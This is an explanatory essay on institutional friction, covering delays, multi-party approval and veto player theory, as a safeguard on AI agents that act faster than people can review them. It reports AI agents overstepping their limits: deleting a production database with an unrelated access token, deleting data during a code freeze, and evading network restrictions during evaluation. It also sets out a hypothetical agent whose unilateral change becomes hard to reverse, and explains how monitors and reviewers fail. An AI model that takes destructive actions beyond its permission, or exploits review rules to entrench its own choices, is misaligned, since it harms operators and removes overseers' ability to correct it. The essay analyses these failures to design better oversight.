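# Institutional friction as a safeguard when AI systems act faster than people can review

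## What institutional friction is, and how AI speed changes the question

Institutional friction is any rule that makes a decision slower or harder to take, by adding either time or people who must agree. A parliament with two chambers has friction, as does a bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer or a regulator that makes a drug company wait for a review. Much of this slowness is deliberate, because the people who designed such institutions expected decisions to be mistaken less often if they had to wait or satisfy several parties. Critics replied from the start that the same rules also stop good decisions.

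The dispute now extends to AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks by sending commands to other software, often without a person watching each step. An agent can complete a harmful action before anyone has time to read what it was about to do. This happened to a small software company in April 2026, and both the company and its cloud provider have published accounts of it.

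### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to keep track of reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent (Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, where engineers test changes away from the live system. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (2026), the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without being told to, tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage, at the cloud provider Railway. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task and sent Railway a single command. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it also permitted deletions. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the live customer database.

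Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, which is quick for a person, but the deletion had finished near the start of that time. On Saturday morning drivers arrived at rental counters where the staff had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, that the chief executive got in touch on Sunday and Railway restored the data within 30 minutes. Railway had held off-site disaster copies the whole time. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that the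 deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen.

Railway already had a safeguard against this accident, but only in its dashboard, which people used. A customer who deleted a volume there had 48 hours to change their mind. Agents used the API, the interface for other software, where the same instruction deleted the volume immediately and permanently. Railway's staff knew about the gap. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and an employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only the dashboard.

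After the incident, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the API. Crane had asked instead for a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself because a person has to agree, for example by text message or email.

Both remedies differ from telling the agent to be careful, which PocketOS had already done. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user had not requested. The list is good evidence that the rules existed, but weak evidence of why the model broke them. Instructions also failed in an earlier, better-known case at Replit, another maker of coding agents. In July 2025, its agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin had a "code and action freeze" in force (Fortune, 2025). A freeze that exists only as an instruction leaves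 the agent able to act, so effective friction for AI agents has to be built into the system that carries out their commands.

### Added time and added consent

*Mandatory latency* is a fixed minimum wait between the decision to act and the act itself. *Multi-party sign-off* is a rule that an action goes ahead only if two or more separate parties approve it. The two work differently, although people often describe both as "slowing things down" and sign-off does take time in practice.

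A delay only gives people a chance to notice a problem, so its value depends on the *detection rate*, meaning how quickly, per hour of waiting, someone finds an existing fault. At PocketOS that rate was very high, because a missing database is hard to overlook, and a 48-hour delay would have left Crane nearly two days to spare. Less obvious faults can take much longer to find. Between May and July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Say No?* that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. A delay of 48 hours, or even a month, would have helped little in that case.

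Sign-off depends on the second party's judgement, and it fails when that judgement is no better than the first party's. Suppose Railway had asked Crane to approve the deletion. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits. The agent had assumed, by its own later account, that the volume belonged only to the staging environment. A busy person could easily have assumed the same and approved the request. When all the reviewers miss a kind of error for the same reason, they have a *shared blind spot*, and adding more reviewers who share it does not help. Reviewers' attention also declines as they approve many requests in a row. This is called *approval fatigue*, and researchers have begun to measure how severe it is when people review AI agents' requests.

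### Two kinds of error, and what counts as undoing one

Every check on decisions can fail by letting a harmful action through (a *false approval*) or by blocking a good action or delaying it until someone abandons it (a *false rejection*). A rejection preserves the *status quo*, the state of affairs that continues if nobody approves anything. A *veto player* is a person or body whose agreement a change requires. Political scientists use *winset* for the set of alternatives that all veto players prefer to the status quo.

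Alexander Hamilton defended the president's veto in *The Federalist 73* (1788), one of the newspaper essays that argued for ratifying the United States Constitution. Critics had complained that a power to stop bad laws is also a power to stop good ones. Hamilton accepted the point but argued that the harm of losing a few good laws would be much smaller than the benefit of preventing "a number of bad ones." His argument assumes that bad proposals are common and that leaving things as they are does little harm. Both assumptions need checking again wherever someone proposes a new veto.

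How much harm a false approval does depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An action is *reversible* if someone can restore the earlier state with tolerable effort and expense, and soon enough to be useful. It is *irreversible* if nobody can. The PocketOS case had elements of both. The data was recovered, but nobody could undo the disruption at the rental counters that Saturday, and for two days Crane had to act as though the data were gone because nobody had told him otherwise. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) describes a worse outcome from October 2026, when an agent reportedly wiped the finished edit of a television season weeks before release. According to the headline, the show cannot air.

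Reversibility also depends partly on design. At Railway, the same deletion could be reversed if made from the dashboard but, as far as customers could tell, not if made through the API. The company changed that within days by altering its software. Abdelwahab gives the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast".

### The old case for slowness, and the old complaint

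James Madison's defence of a second legislative chamber contains both forms of friction. *The Federalist 62* (1788) argues from consent. A senate "doubles the security to the people" because a corrupt scheme needs the agreement of two bodies instead of one. This protection grows as the two bodies become less alike, which matters a good deal for AI, so the designer should make them differ in every way that still lets proper business get done. *The Federalist 63* (1788) argues from time. The public, carried away by passion or misled by interested men, sometimes demands measures that it will later regret, and a senate can "suspend the blow" until reason returns. Madison's example is Athens, which condemned citizens to drink hemlock on one day and voted them statues on the next. A pause would have been enough there, since the Athenians came to the right view on their own. Madison conceded that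 also requiring the agreement of a chamber in which small states had equal votes was a "complicated check" that might sometimes do harm.

The best-known modern complaint comes from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama. *The Decay of American Political Institutions* (2013) argues that American checks and balances, under polarised parties, had become a "vetocracy", a system in which too many actors can block a change in policy. Fukuyama uses an example from the legal scholar Robert Kagan. In the 1970s the Port of Oakland planned to dredge its harbour for larger container ships. It needed approval from at least four federal bodies, including the Army Corps of Engineers and the Environmental Protection Agency, and from their Californian counterparts, and opponents sued over one plan after another for disposing of the toxic mud. The final plan came in 1994, at many times the original estimate.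 *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* (2026) describes such constraints accumulating since the 1960s, to the point where progressives who want to cut carbon emissions have helped create procedural barriers to the transmission lines that would do it. Fukuyama proposes reducing the number of veto points, but he does not regard them all as worthless. According to a summary of his essay *Checks and Balances* in The American Interest, those checks turned back some of President Trump's worst instincts.

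Madison and Fukuyama disagree largely because each had a different status quo in view. Madison thought that "the facility and excess of law-making" were the diseases to which American governments were most liable, so for him a law that failed to pass was usually no great loss. Fukuyama was looking at a harbour too shallow for the ships, where delay left the problem unfixed. The effect of delaying an AI agent also depends on the status quo. Holding a request to delete a database for two days leaves the database working, but holding a request to repair a security hole that attackers are already using gives them two more days to do harm.

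### What speed changes

People create some friction without any rule, by rereading the screen or asking a colleague. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), which announced the new delay, contrasts this with how agents behave: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and sometimes makes things worse by trying to fix it. Institutions that responded immediately to software could rely on a person having written the script, or at least having decided to run it. They can no longer safely assume this with agents, so any hesitation has to come from a rule.

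Most stretches of unattended work are still short. Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, which The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* (2026) summarises, found a median of about 45 seconds per work step. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one step in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. The much longer "time horizons" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measure how long a task would take a person rather than how long the agent runs, as Anthropic cautions in a passage quoted by Ftrain. This matters for review because an agent may run for minutes and produce work that would have taken a person hours, all of which somebody then has to check.

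A short run can also contain many actions. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* (2026) covers a developer's allegation, made in September 2026, that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 files a second. At that rate, some 140,000 more files would be deleted while a reviewer spent five minutes considering the first deletion.

A check placed after an action can't prevent harm that cannot be undone. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the same point about institutions generally, which can control an irreversible decision only before the point of no return. A check placed before the action can prevent such harm, but the agent then has to wait for the person, and the work may slow to the speed of the review.

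Suppose a company's AI agent makes 1,000 changes a day to its payment system, 10 of them harmful. With no check, the company has 10 false approvals a day. If it blocks every change, it has 990 false rejections and the agent gets nothing done. If one employee must approve each change in advance and spends five minutes on each, that employee can review 96 changes in an eight-hour day, and the backlog grows by 904 changes a day. Keeping up would take about 83 hours of review a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Requiring two approvals for every change would double that.

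A 48-hour wait takes no reviewing time by itself. It leaves about 2,000 changes pending at any moment, about 20 of them harmful, and it prevents no harm unless a person or an automated system finds those 20. It also delays every good change by two days, including any that customers needed immediately.

Hamilton made his bet on the assumption that bad laws were plentiful, but in these figures 99 of every 100 changes are good. Blocking all of them would be worthwhile only if the average harmful change did more than 99 times as much damage as the average good change did good. That is absurd for a wrong colour on a receipt, but it may well be true for a change that irreversibly sends customers' money to the wrong accounts.

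The company could also have an *automated reviewer* do the checking. This is a program, often an AI model, that allows or blocks another AI system's actions. It can keep pace with the agent, but Madison's condition still applies, because a reviewer that is the same model as the agent, or a closely related one, may well make the same mistakes.

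## Veto player theory: how required consents limit change

Madison argued that two legislative chambers protect the public better the less alike they are. Two centuries later, the political scientist George Tsebelis built a model that quantifies this idea. In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) compared how easily countries can change their policies by looking at their veto players, the actors whose agreement a change needs. He found labels such as "presidential" and "parliamentary" a poor guide. Constitutions create some veto players, such as the American president, House and Senate, and party politics creates others, such as the members of a coalition government. As Tsebelis (2002) points out in *Veto Players*, this puts the United States in the same group as Italy, where many parties must agree, while Britain and Greece usually have a single veto player each.

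### The winset on a line

Each player in the model has an *ideal point*, the outcome that player would choose if nobody else had a say. Players prefer outcomes closer to their ideal point, so they accept any proposal that is closer to it than the status quo.

Suppose a city spends 20 million dollars a year on its roads, and the council and the mayor must both agree to change the figure. The council would like to spend 50 million, so it accepts any figure closer to 50 million than the current 20 million is, which means anything between 20 and 80 million. The mayor would like to spend 40 million and so accepts anything between 20 and 60 million. *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (Ganghof, 2003) gives the general rule that a player with ideal point *a*, facing a status quo *q*, accepts everything between *q* and 2*a* − *q*. The winset is the overlap between the council's range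 and the mayor's, which runs from 20 to 60 million and is 40 million wide.

Now suppose the city also gives its treasurer a veto. She wants to spend only 25 million, so she accepts any budget between 20 and 30 million. The winset shrinks to that range, a quarter of its former width. If she wanted 15 million instead, she would accept only cuts, while the council and the mayor accept only increases, so the winset would be empty and the budget would stay at 20 million.

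Tsebelis measures *policy stability*, the difficulty of moving far from the status quo, by the size of the winset. He gives several reasons. When fewer alternatives can beat the status quo, it is less likely that any of them will also satisfy an outside requirement, such as a treaty or a court ruling. If change itself is a burden, players will not bother with a small improvement. And a small winset around the status quo rules out large changes even when it permits small ones. When the treasurer must also consent, the road budget can rise by at most 10 million, although the other two would both have accepted 30 million more.

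### Number, distance and cohesion

Stability depends on three features of the veto players, the first of which is their number. Any proposal that satisfies four players also satisfies any three of them, so adding a player can never enlarge the winset. This does not hold for voting in general. Tsebelis gives the example of three legislators who set the defence and social security budgets by majority vote. Unless their ideal points lie on a straight line, some majority can overturn any existing budgets. If each legislator has a veto, there may be no change that all three would accept.

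The winset also shrinks as the players' ideals move apart. If the mayor's ideal falls from 40 million to 30 million, further from the council's 50 million, the mayor accepts nothing above 40 million and their joint winset halves.

When a veto player is a group that decides by majority, its internal cohesion matters if it votes on two or more issues at once, because different majorities can form around different packages. On a single issue, a committee with an odd number of members votes as its middle member would, so cohesion makes no difference. Tsebelis uses a result from the mathematics of voting to show that every such group has a central region, the *yolk*, that is usually small. If the status quo lies at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, and the yolk has radius *r*, then everything the group might accept lies within *d* + 2*r* of that centre. One person whose ideal is 10 units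 from the status quo accepts only outcomes within 10 units of that ideal. A committee whose yolk has the same centre and a radius of 2 might accept some outcomes as far as 14 units from it. A proposer can therefore win approval more easily from a divided committee than from a united one, by looking for whichever majority will agree.

### When another approver adds nothing

Suppose the council and the mayor share the decision with an auditor instead of the treasurer. The auditor would like to spend 45 million, so she accepts anything between 20 and 70. Everything the council and the mayor both accept already lies in that range, so the winset remains 20 to 60 and she never has a reason to use her veto.

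Under Tsebelis's *absorption rule*, a new veto player whose position lies among those of the existing players adds no constraint, wherever the status quo is. He calls such a player absorbed. When positions lie on a line, a player prefers a proposal to the status quo if her ideal point is on the proposal's side of the midpoint between the two. If a council and a mayor are both on that side, so is everyone between them. With several issues, "among" means inside the *Pareto set*, the set of outcomes that nobody can change without making at least one existing player worse off. Tsebelis concludes that simply counting veto players can mislead, since many of them may be absorbed.

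A second approver therefore adds little if it has the same goals as the first and the same beliefs about how to reach them. Beliefs matter because, as Ganghof argues, Tsebelis blurs preferences about outcomes, such as economic growth, with preferences about policies. People form preferences about policies only through their beliefs about what each policy will do, so two people with the same goals may have different ideal points when they vote. Tsebelis expected constitutional judges to be absorbed in most cases, since the parties that appoint them choose people who think as they do. Ganghof's counterexample is German tax policy. Both the parties and the judges believed in taxing different kinds of income equally, but the parties had to weigh this against budgets, elections and efficiency, while the Constitutional Court had to find a legally defensible solution. The parties usually ended up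 favouring unequal taxes and the court equal ones, so the court became a crucial veto player.

The opposite can also happen, when players with different goals come to share a belief. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other rich countries followed, and Australia's Labor government cut rates about as much as Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives did in Britain. Tsebelis attributes this to single-party government, which let both countries adapt quickly. Ganghof replies that the Australian Senate could have vetoed the cuts but did not. He argues that finance ministers had changed their minds about the effects of high tax rates, and that this also brought other players' positions closer together. Once everyone shares a belief, the number of vetoes hardly matters, whether the belief is true or false.

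This qualifies Madison's advice to make the approvers unlike each other. A treasurer who wants to spend less shrinks the winset, but she blocks good road schemes along with bad ones. An approver who has the same goals but different information can object specifically to the mistakes. At PocketOS, a second copy of the coding agent, given the same files, would probably also have assumed that the storage volume belonged to the staging environment. A reviewer with the same aims who could also see live customer traffic reaching that volume would have preferred a different action. A copy can still catch a random slip, but Tsebelis's model leaves out error rates because its players always know which outcome they prefer.

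### The proposer's advantage

The winset is the range of possible changes, and which one happens depends on who makes the proposal. Tsebelis calls a player who can put a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the others an *agenda setter*. If the council is the agenda setter for the road budget, it proposes its own ideal of 50 million. The mayor accepts because 50 million is 10 million from her ideal of 40 million, while the present budget is 20 million from it. If the mayor makes the offer, she proposes 40 million and the council accepts, so road spending differs by 10 million dollars depending on who proposes.

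The proposer's advantage shrinks as more players gain vetoes. Once the treasurer must also agree, nobody can get more than 30 million, so the council and the mayor would both propose a figure just below that, and it no longer matters which of them makes the offer. In the extreme case, the winset is empty and no proposal can pass, so the right to propose gives no advantage.

An AI agent that asks for permission is an agenda setter in this sense. It picks one action out of many, and the reviewer says yes or no. A reviewer who compares the request only with doing nothing will approve any slight improvement, even a plan much worse than others the agent could have offered. Approval is then weak evidence that the action was close to the best available.

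Ganghof doubts that real players are so easily satisfied. An opposition party may refuse a modest improvement because voters would give the government the credit. He describes this with a *sacrifice ratio*: the greatest distance from her ideal policy that a player will accept, divided by the current policy's distance from that ideal. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of one. The mayor is now 20 million from her ideal, so with a ratio of 0.4 she will accept a policy at most 8 million from it, and the council has to come down from 50 million to 48 million. A stubborn approver can therefore get better offers. The ratio can also exceed one. Ganghof suggests that small coalition parties, which gain from being seen to get things done, may agree to changes that leave them slightly worse off on policy. An employee whose manager counts how many requests she clears each day may do the same.

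### How a veto protects a mistake

Tsebelis's model concerns how far policy can move, not whether the movement is an improvement. He describes himself as agnostic about whether stability is desirable, since that depends on the status quo. For example, he expects governments with many veto players to keep running deficits of the size they are used to, high in Italy and low in Switzerland. Many economists had argued instead that such governments run larger deficits because each player demands a share of the budget.

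A mistake gets the same protection once it is in place. The table uses the road budget again, with each player's ideal point in brackets. The last column gives the budgets that cannot be changed because any change would make at least one player worse off.

| Who must agree | Winset when the budget is 20 | Budgets with an empty winset |
|---|---|---|
| Council (50) | 20 to 80 | 50 only |
| Council and mayor (40) | 20 to 60 | 40 to 50 |
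| Council, mayor and auditor (45) | 20 to 60 | 40 to 50 |
| Council, mayor and treasurer (25) | 20 to 30 | 25 to 50 |

Suppose the council, the mayor and the treasurer have agreed on a road budget of 30 million, and an AI agent that manages the city's accounts calculates that the roads need 45 million. If the agent has to get their consent before changing the budget, it stays at 30 million, because the treasurer's ideal is 25 million and she refuses to move further from it.

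Now suppose the agent can change the figure by itself, and the three can only correct it afterwards, again by unanimous agreement. The treasurer proposes going back to 30 million. The council and the mayor both refuse, so the budget stays at 45 million. The council refuses because 45 is much closer to the 50 million it wants, and the mayor because 45 is 5 million from her ideal while 30 is 10 million from it. The people, their wishes and the voting rule are the same in both cases, but the agent's change is now the status quo, so the unanimity rule that would have blocked the change blocks its reversal.

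Extra vetoes also help the agent in this case. When only the council and the mayor have to agree on a correction, the agent can choose any figure from 40 to 50 million, knowing it will stand. If the treasurer must also agree, the safe range widens to 25 to 50 million. Tsebelis makes the same argument about officials and judges, who can act more independently when the legislature finds it hard to agree on overruling them.

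Mistakes that hurt everyone are easier to remove. If the agent enters 80 million by accident, all three players want the figure lower, but they may not get it back to 30. If the council has the power to propose, it would offer 50, and the other two would accept because the alternative is 80. All three would then have agreed to a budget 20 million closer to the council's ideal than it was before the accident.

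Tsebelis notes that "default solution" would be a more accurate term than "status quo", because failing to agree does not always preserve the previous state of affairs. Whoever writes the rules for an AI agent can often choose the default. Suppose an agent changes a budget over which three players hold vetoes. If any one of them can cancel the change within a week, the default is the old budget, and the vetoes work as their designers intended. If cancelling needs all three signatures, the default is the agent's new budget. A cancellation rule works only if the action can be reversed.

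### Tests on real legislatures

Tsebelis tested the model on laws about working time and working conditions in European parliamentary democracies. Countries with one or few veto players passed significant laws more often than countries with many, especially when the many held positions that were far apart. When he counted all laws, however, countries with more veto players passed more. He interprets this to mean that they pass many minor laws and few important ones. The model concerns the size of policy changes, so counting laws is a poor test of it.

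The number of laws has nevertheless been central to the argument about second chambers. A second chamber could raise or lower that number because it writes bills as well as rejecting them, a point Rogers (2003) makes in *The Impact of Bicameralism on Legislative Production* against the common-sense view that it can only lower the number. For example, a single chamber might pass 100 laws a year, while each of two chambers would send the other 100 bills. The two chambers would make 120 laws if each approved 60 of the other's bills, but only 80 if each approved 40.

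Rogers also compared how many laws four American states passed before and after switching between one and two legislative chambers, the only states to have done so. Georgia, Pennsylvania and Vermont each added a second chamber between the 1780s and the 1830s, and on average each passed more laws afterwards, though the increase in Georgia was not statistically significant. Nebraska abolished its second chamber in the 1930s and also passed more laws afterwards. In Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points*, Rogers calls these data "merely illustrative at their very best". Because output rose in all four states, whichever way they switched, the increases could also reflect a general tendency for legislatures to pass more laws over time.

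The theoretical objection is stronger than the data, but it depends on the second chamber's power to start bills, so it does not apply to a reviewer who can only approve or refuse. It would apply to a second AI agent that checks the first agent's actions and also starts its own, since the pair might well do more in total than one agent alone. Whether slower lawmaking produces better laws is a separate question, which researchers have studied by looking at how long bills take and how often legislatures amend them later.

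Ganghof raises harder problems for Tsebelis's evidence. In the labour-law study, the most ideologically diverse government passed only about one law fewer than a single-party government. The result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, and is no longer statistically significant without them. Three of the four lasted unusually long, which gave them more time to pass laws.

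Ganghof worries more about how preferences are measured. Tsebelis estimated the distance between parties mainly from experts' placements of each party on a general left-right scale, which is a crude guide to what a party wanted in a particular labour law. Ganghof argues that if the test had failed, people would have blamed the scale and kept the theory, so the test's success is weak evidence for the theory. Researchers also have considerable freedom to decide who the veto players are. The British government made concessions on pension reform even though, by the usual count, it faced no rival with a veto. One researcher then split the executive into several veto players, which allowed the theory to explain the concessions. Ganghof concludes that the theory may be better regarded as a coherent framework than as a testable claim.

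These criticisms weaken the theory more as an explanation of politics than as a guide to design. If the players have the preferences the theory assumes, its geometry still gives the correct winset. Veto players are also easier to identify in software, where the system itself enforces the list of required approvers. But the designer still has to find out what each approver wants and believes, and this may be harder for an AI model than for a political party, which publishes a manifesto.

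### Too few vetoes and too many

MacIntyre (2001), in *Institutions and Investors*, used the theory to explain why the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998 drove investors out of some countries more than others. Investors want a government to keep its promises, and they trust it more when others can stop it from breaking them. They also want it to act when circumstances change, which is easier when few others have to agree. MacIntyre therefore expected the risk to investors to follow a U-shaped curve as the number of veto players rises. Policy can swing from one position to its opposite when there are too few, and the government cannot carry out even the reforms it has announced when there are too many.

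MacIntyre compared four countries that the crisis hit at about the same time. Indonesia had one veto player, President Suharto. Malaysia also had one, a ruling coalition controlled by its largest party. The Philippines had three, the president and the two chambers of Congress. Thailand had at least six, because any party in its coalition government could threaten to bring it down by leaving. He measured the damage by changes in domestic investment, capital inflows and economic growth between 1996 and 1998. The Philippines suffered least, Malaysia and Thailand suffered badly, and Indonesia suffered most. Yet in September 1996, before the crisis, the magazine Euromoney had given the Philippines the lowest credit rating of the four.

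Events in Thailand show the mechanism at work. By early 1997 many of the country's 91 finance companies were in trouble over property loans. On 3 March the finance minister and the governor of the central bank announced on national television that ten of the weakest had sixty days to raise more capital. Several senior members of the government with interests in some of the ten blocked the measure. The central bank then lent the companies large sums to keep them open. In late June a new finance minister suspended sixteen companies, seven of them from the original ten, and gave them thirty days to arrange mergers. The second-largest party in the coalition prevented that too. By late July, emergency loans to the sixteen had reached 430 billion baht, about a tenth of the country's annual output and more than the companies' own capital. The baht fell by 17 per cent when the central bank stopped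 defending it on 2 July, and by November the prime minister had resigned.

Each veto preserved a status quo that was getting worse every week. MacIntyre accepts that rigidity would be desirable if existing policy were already the best possible, but says it almost never is in a crisis.

In the Philippines, the most urgent decisions did not need the consent of every veto player. The central bank could tighten lending rules without asking Congress, and President Ramos could order a 25 per cent cut in departments' non-staff spending because the law required consent for spending more than the budget but not for spending less. Income tax reform needed both chambers, and it repeatedly missed deadlines before becoming law in December 1997. The country did well partly because its rules let one official act alone on urgent matters, and a designer might learn more from that division of labour than from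 the fact that the country had three veto players.

MacIntyre acknowledges that four cases cannot demonstrate much. The bottom of his curve rests on the Philippines alone, and Indonesia and Malaysia fared very differently although each had one veto player. He attributes the difference to party constraints, since Malaysia's leader needed his party's support and Suharto did not. He also counts veto players differently from Tsebelis, whose absorption rule might have reduced Thailand's six to one or two because the parties hardly differed in ideology. MacIntyre counted them separately because each had a reason to hold out for a share of public money, a kind of bargaining that Tsebelis's model excludes. That choice may be right for Thailand, but Ganghof worries about this kind of discretion in counting.

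A larger study, Prabha and Willett's *Political influences on the costs of banking crises in emerging market economies* (2008), found that countries lost more output in banking crises when they had either too few veto players or too many. This makes the U-shaped pattern less likely to be an accident of four countries. But the study covers crises, when the status quo is usually bad, so it gives no reason to think that the same number of approvers would be best for routine decisions.

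### Standstill followed by sudden change

Tsebelis models one decision at a time, but friction also affects the timing of change over many years. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, argue that it produces long periods of standstill broken by abrupt shifts, which they call punctuations. They compare this to an earthquake, in which friction holds two plates of the earth's crust in place until the pressure is great enough to move them suddenly.

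Their leading example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress reformed it in 1939 and then made only two very minor adjustments in ten years, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged change and members introduced 54 bills on the subject in 1941 alone. In 1950 Congress raised benefits by 77 per cent and extended the scheme to many more people. Spending grew by 3 per cent in the fiscal year before the 1950 reform, 25 per cent in the next and 37 per cent in the one after that.

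Without friction, a government would respond to each new piece of information in proportion to its importance, but with friction it does nothing until acting is worth the effort of getting everyone to agree. Suppose a pension needs to rise by 2 per cent of its starting value each year to keep up with prices, and a new law is worth the effort only once the gap has reached 20 per cent. Pensioners would see no change for nine years and then a rise of 20 per cent in the tenth.

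To test this, Jones and colleagues assembled 305,486 observations of change in budgets, laws, presidential orders, congressional hearings, news coverage, elections and share prices. For each series they calculated the *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. An ordinary bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. A higher figure means that very small and very large changes are both more common, and middling ones rarer. The researchers predicted that kurtosis would rise with the difficulty of reaching agreement. It averaged 6.37 for elections, share prices and news coverage, 22.84 for hearings, laws and other stages of policymaking, and 72.42 for budgets.

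The averages follow the predicted order, but some of the individual figures do not. Laws, which need both chambers and the president, had a lower kurtosis (23.81) than hearings in either chamber (about 29), even though hearings are far easier to arrange. Presidential orders had a kurtosis of 9.75, well below what Jones and colleagues expected, but this fits a simple count of consents, since the president signs such orders alone. Kurtosis is also very sensitive to a few extreme values, so the calculation left out changes of more than 1,000 per cent.

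The comparison with a bell curve also assumes that the pressures on government follow a bell curve, so that any departure from it must come from the institutions. Desmarais (2019), in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking*, questions this. According to a summary by the teaching site PoliSciData, he found that inputs such as answers to opinion surveys vary more in some periods than in others. Pooling calm and turbulent years then produces a distribution with a tall peak and heavy tails, even if the government responds smoothly throughout. The objection applies less to comparisons between institutions that faced the same events over the same years, and in those comparisons the gap between budgets and hearings still needs explaining.

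Later data are mixed. *Measuring the stasis* (2024) covers the United States from 1948 to 2020, a period in which growing hostility between the parties made agreement harder. Budget changes became more punctuated over that time, as the theory predicts, but lawmaking became less so. The article interprets this as a shift towards fewer laws with more at stake in each. That is plausible, but a simple version of the friction theory would have predicted more punctuation in both.

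If friction does bunch changes together, it removes one of the main advantages of going slowly. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) recall that earlier scholars expected officials to proceed in small steps partly because small mistakes are easier to reverse. A procedure that makes every change laborious discourages small steps. People who need three signatures for each alteration to a computer system have good reason to save up twenty alterations and submit them together. The combined request is harder for approvers to understand, and if something goes wrong, it is harder to tell which alterations to undo.

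## Whether slower lawmaking produces fewer errors

Madison expected a pause to help legislators see their mistakes. Parliaments are a good place to test this because they record the date of each step of a bill and often amend laws that turn out badly. A pause helps only if somebody examines the bill during the extra time and the examination improves it. There is good evidence about how parliaments use the time, but much weaker evidence that more time improves the laws.

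### What makes a bill slow

Disagreement is the obvious cause of slow lawmaking. If a small winset, the set of alternatives that could replace the status quo, makes change harder, it should also lengthen bargaining. König (2007), in *Divergence or convergence?*, tested this on 9,131 laws that the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed between 1984 and 1999. The proposals went to the Council, where member governments vote, and some also went to the European Parliament. König estimated each government's position from its parties' manifestos and measured disagreement as the distance between the two most extreme governments.

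Wider disagreement was associated with slower decisions in agriculture, trade and the internal market, which together made up 63 per cent of the proposals, but not in a fourth area, which the EU calls "common rules". Proposals that needed only a qualified majority of governments moved much faster than those that needed unanimity. The Parliament's involvement slowed decisions modestly. The median time from proposal to decision rose from about 100 days in the 1980s to about 140 in the early 1990s.

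Studies like this use *survival analysis*, a set of statistical methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. These methods can include bills that were still pending when the data ended. If a bill has waited 900 days without a decision, its passage takes more than 900 days, and leaving it out would make the process look faster than it is.

The results can depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the analysis. Golub (2007), in *Survival Analysis and European Union Decision-making*, argued that four earlier studies of the EU were too flawed for their conclusions to be reliable. When he reanalysed his own data, he agreed with König that, for the most important types of law, majority voting sped up decisions, while extreme disagreement and a stronger Parliament slowed them down. But he also found that decisions became faster as the EU admitted more members, whereas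 König expected new members with different views to make them slower. A new member gains a veto only under unanimity, so enlargement need not slow a body that decides by majority.

Some disagreement never appears in the parliamentary record. Däubler (2008), in *Veto Players and Welfare State Change*, studied bills on pensions and other social benefits in Belgium, Germany and the United Kingdom. Bills from ordinary members of the governing parties took longer when the government had more parties, when those parties were further apart, and when the opposition controlled a second chamber that had to consent. None of these factors affected how long cabinet bills took. According to Borghetto (2012), in *Legislative processes as sequences*, Däubler suspected that ministers had settled more of their differences before a cabinet bill reached parliament, and that they could also use their control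 of the agenda to pass it faster.

### Waiting and examination

A bill can also be slow because it is waiting behind other bills. Borghetto begins by quoting the political scientist Arthur Bentley, who wrote in 1908 that most successful bills had to win "a fight with other bills for space in the calendar" rather than a fight with opponents. Borghetto divides the passage of ordinary Italian laws adopted between 1987 and 2008 into stages. The averages for the first of the two chambers were as follows.

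| Stage in the first chamber | Average days |
|---|---|
| Waiting for assignment to a committee | 46 |
| Waiting for the committee to start discussing it | 107 |
| From the start to the end of committee discussion | 146 |
| From the end of committee discussion to the chamber's approval | 32 |

The bill spent 153 of these 331 days, or 46 per cent, waiting for its first discussion. The true share of idle time must be higher, because the 146 days in committee include days when the committee was discussing something else, and the last 32 include any wait for a place on the chamber's agenda.

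These bills succeeded, but in the two parliaments that sat from 1996 to 2006, nearly 15,000 bills, almost 70 per cent of the total, never reached a committee discussion. Members often introduce bills to please their constituents or party leaders and don't expect them to pass, so these shouldn't all be counted as false rejections.

Waiting can be useful. Italian committees can pass some laws without a vote of the whole chamber if support is very broad, and Borghetto suspects that sponsors used some of the delay to build that support. But this is negotiation, and it may never involve checking the text. Some very long laws were also among the fastest, because governments hurried them through to deal with economic trouble, for example to qualify for the euro, so the laws that most needed careful reading did not always get it.

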